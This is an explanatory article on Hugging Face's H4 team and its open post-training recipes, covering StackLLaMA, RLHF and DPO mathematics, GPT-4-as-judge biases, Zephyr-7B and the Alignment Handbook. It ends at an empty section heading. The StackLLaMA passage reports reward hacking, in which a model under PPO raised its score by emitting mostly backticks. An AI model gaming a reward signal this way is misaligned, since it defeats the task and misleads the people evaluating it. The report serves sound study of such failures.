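# Hugging Face's H4 team and its open recipes for aligning open-weight models

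## How the H4 team began and what it built before Zephyr (late 2022 to September 2023)

H4 is a small research team at Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers and firms share machine-learning models and datasets. Hugging Face set up the team in January 2023 to work out in public how to turn a language model into a chat assistant. H4 publishes its models with the data, code and settings another group would need to repeat the training, a package it calls a recipe. It is best known for Zephyr-7B, a chat model from October 2023, and the Alignment Handbook, a repository of recipes that anyone can run. H4 builds on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download even if the developer has not published the data and code.

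### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Given a question, the base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because its training text also contains lists of questions. Post-training is everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write example answers to prompts, and the base model trains on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This teaches the model to imitate the examples, but not which of two passable answers is better. To teach that, developers collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

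Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those pairs to train a chat model. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, which Nathan Lambert and three co-authors published in December 2022, divides the process into three steps. Developers first pretrain a language model, and often fine-tune it too. They then train a reward model, usually another language model, which takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Finally, they train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers train the reward model on comparisons because people use rating scales differently, which makes absolute scores noisy.

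For the last step most early projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. The chat model writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that PPO maximizes has a second term:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL

Here *r* is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chat model's token probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen copy made before this step, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Lambert and colleagues explained that without the penalty, the chat model can start producing gibberish that happens to earn a high score. PPO learns only from answers the current model has just written, so training requires continually generating and scoring new text, with several large models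 in memory at once.

### The team and its name

The name H4 stands for "helpful, honest, harmless and huggy". The first three words were already a slogan in the field, and Hugging Face added the fourth. Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed the original three in 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, as a simple statement of what an aligned assistant should be. A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task, an honest one gives accurate information and does not mislead people about itself, and a harmless one avoids offence and refuses to help with dangerous acts.

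The H4 team formed in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. People at Hugging Face began asking what it would take to reproduce ChatGPT's abilities with open models and libraries. H4 could use a company cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, the standard chips for AI training at the time. Few academic groups had a comparable cluster. Hugging Face did not sell the team's tools directly.

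TechCrunch counted two members of the H4 team in November 2023, Lewis Tunstall and Ed Beeching, but the Zephyr paper from the month before lists fourteen authors under the H4 name. The paper's byline included people from elsewhere in the company, among them maintainers of its training libraries, staff who ran its evaluations and its co-founder Thomas Wolf. TechCrunch most likely counted only the people whose main job was H4, and by then two central figures were no longer included.

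Those two were Lambert and Nazneen Rajani. In January 2023 they had written, with colleagues, *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?*, an explainer comparing the training methods behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Lambert, a reinforcement learning researcher, wrote much of the team's public explanation of RLHF and then moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In mid-2026 he described himself in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, as navigating a "career change after Ai2". Rajani led the team's main study of evaluation and later founded the start-up Collinear AI.

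H4 is easy to confuse with TRL, Hugging Face's open library of post-training algorithms. TRL is older, and the December 2022 explainer already listed it among the main open tools for RLHF, along with TRLX, an expanded version that the research group CarperAI built for larger models. TRL supplies the algorithms, such as the PPO trainer. H4 chooses a base model, assembles the data, finds settings that work, runs the training with TRL and publishes the result. People moved freely between the two, and their first large joint project shows how they divided the work.

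### StackLLaMA

Hugging Face published that project, StackLLaMA, on 5 April 2023. It applied SFT, reward modelling and PPO to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had released to researchers in February. The reward model's page, *Llama-se-rm-peft*, lists seven authors, including Tunstall, Beeching, Lambert, Rajani and Leandro von Werra, who started TRL.

Preference labels from paid annotators were expensive, so the team took existing ones from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Following Askell and colleagues, H4 scored each answer as the base-2 logarithm of one plus its number of upvotes, rounded to a whole number, with one more point if the answer was accepted. Answers with 7 and 10 upvotes both score 3, while an answer with 15 scores 4. Rounding can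 thus give answers with similar votes the same score, and a tie yields no preference.

Hugging Face then processed H4's dataset into *StackExchange Paired*, which uses the answers' scores to match a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one to the same question. It keeps at most ten pairs per question. A question with twenty answers could otherwise supply up to 190 pairs and outweigh questions with fewer answers. The dataset contains more than ten million pairs.

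Memory was the next obstacle. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* explains that each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value and 8 for the optimizer's records, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes 70 gigabytes before any training computation, and an 80-gigabyte A100 would run out. The team loaded the model at one byte per parameter, froze it, and trained only small added layers, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This cut the requirement to roughly 1.2 to 1.4 gigabytes per billion parameters and made the method usable by people with one good GPU.

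The reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, with 50,000 more held back for testing. For each pair it scored both answers, and training minimized

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Only the difference between the scores matters. The finished model reached an accuracy of 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The StackLLaMA team pointed out that people would find many of these pairs hard to call too.

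The StackLLaMA reward model did less well in an outside test. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran it on 17,622 pairs of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. People had recorded a clear preference in each pair, and the model agreed with them 56.1% of the time, slightly less than the 56.7% it would have scored by always picking the longer answer. These pairs are hard for any model that has not trained on them, and the best model that Rosset and colleagues built scored only 61.3%.

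In their other main test, Rosset and colleagues mixed the answers to each Stack Exchange question with about forty answers to related questions, and measured how near the top each model ranked the answer with the most votes. On a scale where 100 means always first, StackLLaMA's reward model scored 26.8 and GPT-4 scored 45.5. A far smaller model, with 220 million parameters, scored 31.2 when trained on votes alone and 64.3 when its training also included off-topic answers as bad examples. This points to a gap in StackLLaMA's training pairs, which always contain two answers to the same question and so don't train a reward model to prefer on-topic answers. The votes are also flawed, because early answers collect more of them and popular answers become more popular.

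*StackLlama*, the team's write-up, describes PPO runs in which the reward suddenly shot up while the model's answers consisted mostly of backticks, the marks programmers type around a block of code. Answers containing code tend to rank higher on Stack Exchange, so the reward model had learned to score them higher, and the easiest way to raise the reward during PPO was to produce backticks. The team saw this failure fairly rarely and relied on the KL penalty to contain it.

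The penalty could fail too. A true KL divergence is never negative, but the software estimated it from the tokens the model generated. If the generation settings changed how the model chose tokens, for instance by preventing it from stopping before a minimum length, the estimate could fall below zero, and the training would then reward the model for drifting away from the frozen copy. *StackLlama* describes the released model as "the result of many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps". It leaves comparison with other models for later.

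StackLLaMA showed that a small team could run all of RLHF with open tools, but gave little evidence that the PPO stage had made a better assistant. The model was also trained on the preferences of Stack Overflow users. According to the reward model's page, most respondents to the site's user survey were white or European men aged 25 to 34. H4's next model, StarChat, used no preference data. Released in May 2023, it was a coding assistant that the team made by supervised fine-tuning of StarCoder, an open model for writing code, on dialogues.

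### How to tell whether a chat model is good

By then, developers were releasing new open chat models every week, often claiming that they rivaled ChatGPT, and there was no agreed way to check. Two benchmarks from 2023, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, became standard. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10, and the average is the model's score. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each with the answer from a fixed reference model, at first OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

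In June 2023, Rajani, Lambert and colleagues tested how closely such scores match the human judgments they stand in for, and reported the results in Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?*. They collected answers to 327 human-written prompts from four open chat models. Annotators from the data company Scale AI compared the answers two at a time on a scale from 1 (the first is much better) to 8 (the second is much better), and the team had GPT-4 make the same comparisons. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 67-point lead means winning about 60% of the time.

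| Median Elo rating | Human raters | GPT-4 | GPT-4, human-written answers included | GPT-4, told to correct its position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 1140 | 1134 | 1148 | 1066 |
| Koala-13B | 1073 | 1082 | 1097 | 1105 |
| OpenAssistant-12B | 986 | 972 | 985 | 1075 |
| Answers written by people | – | – | 940 | 916 |
| Dolly-12B | 802 | 812 | 824 | 835 |

The first two columns show that GPT-4 and the annotators ranked the four models in the same order, but four is a small sample. GPT-4 also returned a 1 far too often, favouring whichever answer came first. The team had shuffled the order of the answers, so much of this error cancelled out in the averages. When the team added a warning about the bias to the prompt, the bias reversed, and Vicuna fell from first place to third.

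GPT-4 also ranked answers by trained human writers below those of three of the four models. Asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, a human writer answered "Fiction". Koala wrote a paragraph that wrongly described the heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love with her. GPT-4 gave Koala's answer the strongest possible preference, calling it more detailed and accurate. Rajani and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 rewarded length and favoured models trained on text from OpenAI's systems. Its ratings agreed least with people's on tasks where answers can be plainly wrong, with a correlation of 0.33 for writing code compared with 0.60 for brainstorming.

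Later work confirmed the concern about position. Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that reordering the answers could make Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions, with ChatGPT as the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), repeated trials gave highly consistent verdicts, which rules out chance as the cause, and the size of the bias varied with the judge and the task. The direction of the bias also varies. CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that eight models, taken together, chose the answer labelled "Response B" about 61% of the time. MT-Bench in its usual form avoids position bias by grading one answer at a time, but this does not stop the judge from favouring long answers or GPT-4's own style.

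Tests with a single right answer turned out to have troubles of their own. H4's page on the Hugging Face site hosted the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their scores on four automatic tests. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects with four options per question. In June 2023 users noticed that LLaMA-65B, then the top model, scored far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software. Three programs in common use all claimed to measure MMLU, and they marked the exam differently:

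| Share of MMLU questions correct | Original code | HELM (Stanford) | Harness (used by the leaderboard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The original code, from the Berkeley researchers who devised the test, compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest. HELM gives credit only if the next token the model produces, out of all possible tokens, is the right letter. The Harness, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the whole answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed slightly. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B under the Harness but clearly lost to it under the other two programs. EleutherAI's volunteers changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging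 Face began rerunning every model.

The problem persisted after the fix. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* was still comparing developers' reported scores with its own standardized runs. Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests that year. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives reasons including that MMLU contained errors and that some developers had fine-tuned models on material from other tests.

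### Summer 2023

In May 2023 researchers at Stanford had published direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, but few open projects had taken it up. Most open chat models that their makers called aligned had only been through SFT, and in June Lambert wrote in the Interconnects post *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* that the open community was at the first step of the path Anthropic had laid out. Some models had gone further. Stability AI released StableVicuna, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in April, and in July Meta released Llama 2 chat models trained with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons. Meta released the weights but not the comparisons, so outsiders could not repeat the training. The few public preference datasets came mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and the volunteer project OpenAssistant.

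## Zephyr: training a chat model on AI feedback (October 2023)

In October 2023 H4 released Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO. Human preference data was scarce, so the team used preferences from GPT-4 instead. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, called the approach distillation, because a smaller model learns from the outputs and judgements of stronger ones. They wanted a model "aligned to user intent", meaning one that gives helpful answers, and left safety for later work. H4 released an alpha version first and a beta version later that month. The paper covers beta, as does this account except where it names alpha.

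### The dialogues and the preferences

H4 started from Mistral 7B, a base model that the French company Mistral AI had released a few weeks earlier. The team used UltraChat for SFT, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5-turbo had generated without any human questions. After a first run on the whole collection, the model made capitalization mistakes and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. H4 corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unwanted replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues. It then trained the final model on them for one epoch, or one pass through the data.

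The preferences came from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset by a group based mainly at Tsinghua University. The group gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from the small open model Alpaca-7B to GPT-4 and included H4's own StarChat. GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each rating. All four answers were in the same prompt, which helped keep the ratings consistent.

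DPO trains on pairs of answers, so H4 averaged each answer's four ratings, marked the answer with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the answers in each pair easier to tell apart and the pairs less varied. Averaging hides disagreement between the ratings. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that a single verdict forces a choice between two answers even when one is more helpful and the other is safer.

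Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts by asking three students to judge 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, between 54.7% and 58.1%. GPT-4 therefore predicted one person's preferences about as well as another person would have.

### How DPO works

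StackLLaMA had needed two stages to learn from preference pairs, a reward model and then PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one stage is enough. They started from the same goal as RLHF, which is to find the model π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the frozen copy, in Zephyr's case the SFT model. This problem has an exact solution. If π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, the best possible model is

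π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the frozen copy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible answer, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the KL term is written as the average of log(π/π_ref), the quantity to maximize for each prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π_best). Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence is zero when π matches π_best and positive otherwise, so no model does better than π_best.

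Nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Tunstall and colleagues printed this formula without the first logarithm, evidently by mistake, since their training objective includes it. The reward-model loss that StackLLaMA used, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π_best gives the DPO loss:

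loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − β log [π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] )

The expression inside σ, called the margin, measures how much further the model has moved towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one since training began.

Suppose β is 0.1, as it was for Zephyr. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 8, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1.0 and the loss drops to 0.313. If training instead lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 15, the margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 15) = 1.0 and the loss is still 0.313, even though the model has become about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer.

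Zephyr's training made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely. The training log in Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* reports rewards, which are β times the change in log-probability. On pairs held back from training, the final average reward was −4.52 for chosen answers and −8.32 for rejected ones. With β at 0.1, their log-probabilities had fallen by about 45 and 83. Lambert's November 2023 Interconnects post, *RLHF progress*, describes falling rewards as normal in DPO.

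The lost probability has to go to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. It is benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Catastrophic displacement can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) traces the problem partly to pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers resemble each other, which are common in datasets built like UltraFeedback. Zephyr's chat scores rose during DPO, so most of the lost probability probably went to answers that GPT-4 would rate at least as highly, though H4 did not check this directly.

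### Settings and the two releases

H4 ran DPO for three epochs with batches of 32 pairs and a learning rate of 5e-7. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the usual default, according to Interconnects, is 3e-4, which is 600 times higher. Lambert thought the low rate accounted for a large part of DPO's success and suspected that something about UltraFeedback also helped. A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s. DPO doesn't generate text during training, and because the frozen copy doesn't change, its probabilities can be computed once and stored. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert estimates that storing them cuts peak memory use by about half.

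The alpha version trained on the preferences for only one epoch. Judging by the training log in Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Alpha*, it used a β of 0.05 rather than 0.1, and so a weaker penalty for departing from the frozen copy. Alpha scored 6.88 on MT-Bench, barely more than Mistral AI's own chat version of the same base model, and beta scored 7.34. More than one setting changed between alpha and beta, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra epochs helped.

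### Results

| Model | Parameters | Training after the base model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr beta | 7B | SFT and DPO, AI feedback | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7B | SFT | 6.84 | – |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 7B | PPO, AI feedback | 6.19 | 87.83 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70B | RLHF, human feedback | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70B | SFT | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.37 |
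| GPT-4 | not public | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.28 |

The comparison with Llama 2 Chat drew the most attention. Zephyr is a tenth of its size and was trained without human preference labels, which Meta had relied on. It scored higher on MT-Bench and slightly lower on AlpacaEval, where the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Zephyr was the best 7B model on both benchmarks at the time. Interconnects called it the first model "to really make a splash with DPO".

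The larger model, Llama 2 Chat, still did better on MMLU, a test of knowledge, answering 69.8% of questions correctly compared with Zephyr's 61.4%. Zephyr was also weak at mathematics and coding. Hugging Face reported that it solved 12.7% of the school word problems in GSM8K. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported 28.0% with worked examples in the prompt.

Even an example that Tunstall and colleagues chose to show progress in mathematics contains an error. The task is to find the total spending of a start-up that spends $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model answered $16,000, while Zephyr correctly answered $12,000. When asked about a third year at half the second year's spending, Zephyr correctly calculated $2,000 for that year but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

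### What each stage contributed

To find out which stages mattered, H4 trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch per stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins, ± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 ± 1.63 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 ± 1.23 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.54 ± 1.44 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 ± 1.22 |

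DPO failed without SFT. The model could answer a question but had not learned when to stop, and after answering, it kept printing the markers that separate conversation turns.

Adding DPO after SFT raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00 and the AlpacaEval score from 85.65% to 86.07%. Tunstall and colleagues reported "a large increase in both benchmarks", but the AlpacaEval gain amounts to three or four of the 805 instructions, well within the margin of error. The MT-Bench gain is more substantial, although the test has only 80 questions and the paper gives no margin of error for it. When Ivison and colleagues used nearly the same DPO settings on a 7B Llama 2 model, the AlpacaEval score rose by 11 points and the MT-Bench score stayed flat. DPO on UltraFeedback seems to improve chat scores, but neither benchmark alone reliably measures how much.

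A second round of SFT on the answers that GPT-4 rated highest lowered both scores. The paper describes this as having no impact, but the seven-point drop on AlpacaEval is far outside the margin of error. DPO used the same prompts and the same best answers, so the model's gains evidently came from contrasting those answers with worse ones, not from imitation alone.

### Overfitting that did no visible harm

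After the first epoch of DPO, Zephyr began to memorize its training pairs and soon ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in all of them. Its training loss was about 0.5 at the end of the first epoch, dropped below 0.1 as soon as the pairs repeated, and ended near 0.01. On pairs held back from training, the loss rose from a low of 0.496 early in the first epoch to 0.7496 at the end, above the 0.693 of a model with no DPO training.

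Although such a curve would normally be a reason to stop early, the final model still ranked 78% of the held-back pairs correctly, about the same share as in the first epoch. The size of the margins had changed. The loss grows steeply when the model is confidently wrong, so large mistakes on about a fifth of the pairs can outweigh correct rankings on the rest. Chat benchmarks measure only the answers the model writes, not that confidence. The highest MT-Bench score came from one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. After more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the scores worse.

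H4 chose the number of epochs by comparing MT-Bench scores, then reported the best run's score on the same benchmark, which tends to inflate the result. Interconnects notes that differences as small as those between the team's runs are often considered noise. Lambert wrote that it was not clear that training for longer had really changed the model.

### The case against distillation

H4's critics had a more basic worry that GPT-4 had both chosen the preferred answers in training and graded the finished model. A model could score well by learning GPT-4's preferences, including its preference for long answers. Tunstall and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their study, and they reported no human ratings of Zephyr. Ivison and colleagues found that Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,721 characters, against 1,090 for GPT-4's own. With a fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge,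 they measured a win rate of 86.3% rather than 90.6%.

Cui and colleagues tested the usual defence, that GPT-4's judgements stand in well for people's, on a 13B model that they had trained with PPO on UltraFeedback. Across three benchmarks, the model won 67.3% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged and 64.3% when people did, but the gaps were larger on some benchmarks. On questions from UltraChat, the model's win rate was 61.0% with GPT-4 judging and only 46.3% with people, while on another set people rated the model more favourably than GPT-4 did. *Preference Leakage* (2025) later named and defined the general problem, in which a judge inflates a model's score because the judge is related to the model that generated the training data, and found that it does occur. This is not a direct measurement of Zephyr, but it makes the model's exact place in the rankings hard to trust.

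UltraFeedback, which Zephyr was trained on, also includes every question from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and one of the four tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Zephyr scored 57.4 on it, the best of the 7B models in the paper and well above Llama 2 Chat's 44.9. GPT-4 had TruthfulQA's reference answers to help it rate honesty, so the preference data also leaked some information about the correct answers. Cui and colleagues had removed 48 prompts that overlapped with AlpacaEval and two other test sets, and advised users to check for overlap with any others.

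Ivison and colleagues found the overlap when they used the dataset, and left TruthfulQA out of their comparisons for every model trained on that dataset. Nobody has shown how much the overlap raised Zephyr's score, but the score is no longer evidence that the model is truthful. The problem spread with H4's version of the data. In a Hugging Face discussion called *TruthfulQA contamination*, the user YodelJudo asked the makers of another model whether theirs was affected, and pointed them to cleaned copies from Ai2 and the data company Argilla.

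A deeper objection is that imitation may copy a stronger model's style without its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13B parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and coding, and more imitation data did not help. The answers were confident and well organized, and raters without expertise missed the errors. Larger base models improved the results, and so did narrow imitation. Training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia brought a model close to ChatGPT on that one task.

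Zephyr fits these findings better than its makers' account suggests. It had a strong base model, as Gudibande and colleagues recommended. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that DPO improved performance on academic tests, but they did not report how Zephyr scored before DPO. They compared it with other finished chat models, only one of which was built on Mistral 7B. Studies that compared scores before and after preference tuning found little change. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, PPO on UltraFeedback raised the average score on knowledge and reasoning tests from 63.3 to 64.3. Ivison and colleagues saw almost no effect of DPO on MMLU. Preference tuning at this scale mainly changed how the model presented what it had already learned. That can still be useful in an assistant, and DPO does not simply train a model to copy a teacher's text. Lambert cites 2025 research finding that the gap in quality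 between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than which models wrote them.

The last objection was legal, because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and H4 trained Zephyr on GPT-3.5's dialogues and GPT-4's ratings. H4 took both datasets from groups that had already published them, and it is unclear whether the terms bind people who download such data. Hugging Face released Zephyr under the permissive MIT licence, although another version of its model card for Zephyr alpha lists a licence that rules out commercial use. Neither licence could waive any rights OpenAI had. Better open-weight models later made it possible to avoid this problem. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, Ai2 built preference pairs by taking the chosen answers from the 32B version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the rejected ones from the 0.6B version, which Qwen3's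 licence allows.

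## The Alignment Handbook: adoption, corrections and safety (November 2023 to April 2024)

On 10 November 2023 H4 released the code that had trained Zephyr as the first part of the Alignment Handbook, a code repository that consists mostly of scripts and recipes. Each of the four scripts runs one kind of training: continued pretraining, which trains a base model further on plain text in a new language or subject; SFT; DPO; or ORPO, a later method that combines SFT with preference tuning. A recipe is a settings file that holds all the parameters of a single run, such as the learning rate and β. To rebuild Zephyr, a user runs the SFT script with one recipe and the DPO script with another. To train on different data, the user copies a recipe and edits it.

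The scripts can train all of a model's weights across many GPUs, or only small LoRA layers on modest hardware. The team wrote in the README of Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook* that few public resources covered how to train such models, what data to collect and what to measure. They also promised reward modelling and rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers and then trains on the best one, but by mid-2025 the README's list of scripts still included neither. The repository has more than 5,300 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, and 29 people have contributed changes, though Tunstall made about half of them. The models that other groups built with the recipes are better evidence of use than stars, which show interest more than use.

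H4 released a dataset called No Robots on the same day. It contains 10,000 instructions with answers, all written by people and modelled on the data that OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Nearly half ask for a piece of writing, and only 350 involve code. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* warns that benchmarks judged by GPT-4 favour models distilled from GPT models, so a model trained on No Robots may score lower than one trained on synthetic data. It recommends also entering models in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. The card's sections on who the writers were and how they worked are blank, and the dataset's licence rules out commercial use. H4 kept using synthetic data in its next chat recipes, and its main SFT dataset in February 2024 was still UltraChat.

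### Who reused the recipe

Ai2 adopted Zephyr's settings within weeks. For its Tülu 2 models, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes on 326,154 examples, some written by people and some by other models. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, as H4 had. The largest run took about seven days on a 512-core Google TPU machine. Lambert, who had worked on both projects, wrote in Interconnects that the first 70-billion-parameter run succeeded with settings copied directly from Zephyr, which had never happened to him before.

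| Tülu 2 model | AlpacaEval, before and after DPO (% wins) | TydiQA, before and after DPO | Average of seven tests, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

This was a demanding test of the recipe because Ai2 changed the base model, the SFT data and the training software as well as the model size, yet the chat gains remained. At 70B, most of the gain came in the first two epochs, which added about five and four points respectively on AlpacaEval. Lambert said the team kept the third epoch mostly based on "vibes".

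Ivison and colleagues concluded that DPO improved chat "without degrading model capabilities", but their TydiQA scores don't support this. TydiQA is a question-answering test in many languages, and the 70B model's score on it fell by a third after DPO, enough to lower its average over all seven tests. The training data was probably mostly English, which may have weakened the model's other languages. TydiQA also measures how closely an answer's words match a short reference, so fuller answers could have lowered the score even if the model's abilities hadn't declined. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

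Other groups used the handbook in smaller ways. In *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT NeoX*, EleutherAI used the handbook's Zephyr settings to compare the speed of its own training library with TRL's. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Question*, the user eengad asked whether the makers of a Zephyr-style version of Google's Gemma 2B had set β to 0.1, which eengad believed was the handbook's default. The reply was that they had used 0.01, the value in the handbook's file for Zephyr, and that a newer recipe probably used 0.05. The Zephyr paper gives 0.1, ten times the value in the file, so anyone trying to repeat the original run might still have to guess which to use.

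### A fault in the preference data

The data company Argilla found a more serious mismatch while sorting UltraFeedback by score. GPT-4 had harshly criticized some answers yet given them 10 out of 10. Argilla found hundreds of these answers, reported the fault to the dataset's makers and to H4, and later narrowed the suspect examples to about 2,000.

The fault affected Zephyr because of how H4 had picked the chosen answers. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they took the answer with the highest mean score, which would be the average of GPT-4's four ratings. According to Argilla, the data H4 released instead used the overall score that came with GPT-4's written critique, and that score contained the errors. When Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four ratings, the chosen answer changed in about half of them. Argilla reported in its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* that H4 had responded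 quickly and run an extra experiment to check the new method.

Argilla then trained Notus, starting from Zephyr's SFT model and changing only the preference data. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 7.34, and 91.42% on AlpacaEval, compared with 90.60%. Argilla announced that Notus had surpassed both Zephyr and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AlpacaEval, but it led Zephyr by only about seven of the 805 instructions and Claude 2 by less than one. Notus also did slightly better than Zephyr on some tests of knowledge and mathematics, scoring 63.03 on MMLU, compared with 61.07, and 15.16 on GSM8K, compared with 12.74.

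Replacing half of the chosen answers made surprisingly little difference. The 2,000 suspect examples are only about 3% of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, so most of the replacements probably swapped one good answer for another. DPO may not depend much on which good answer it learns from, as long as the rejected one is worse. The two chat benchmarks may also have been too coarse to register the improvement. H4 did adopt a repaired dataset. The model card for *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, which H4 trained in early 2024, lists a version of the UltraFeedback pairs with "fixed" in its name.

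### DPO, IPO and KTO

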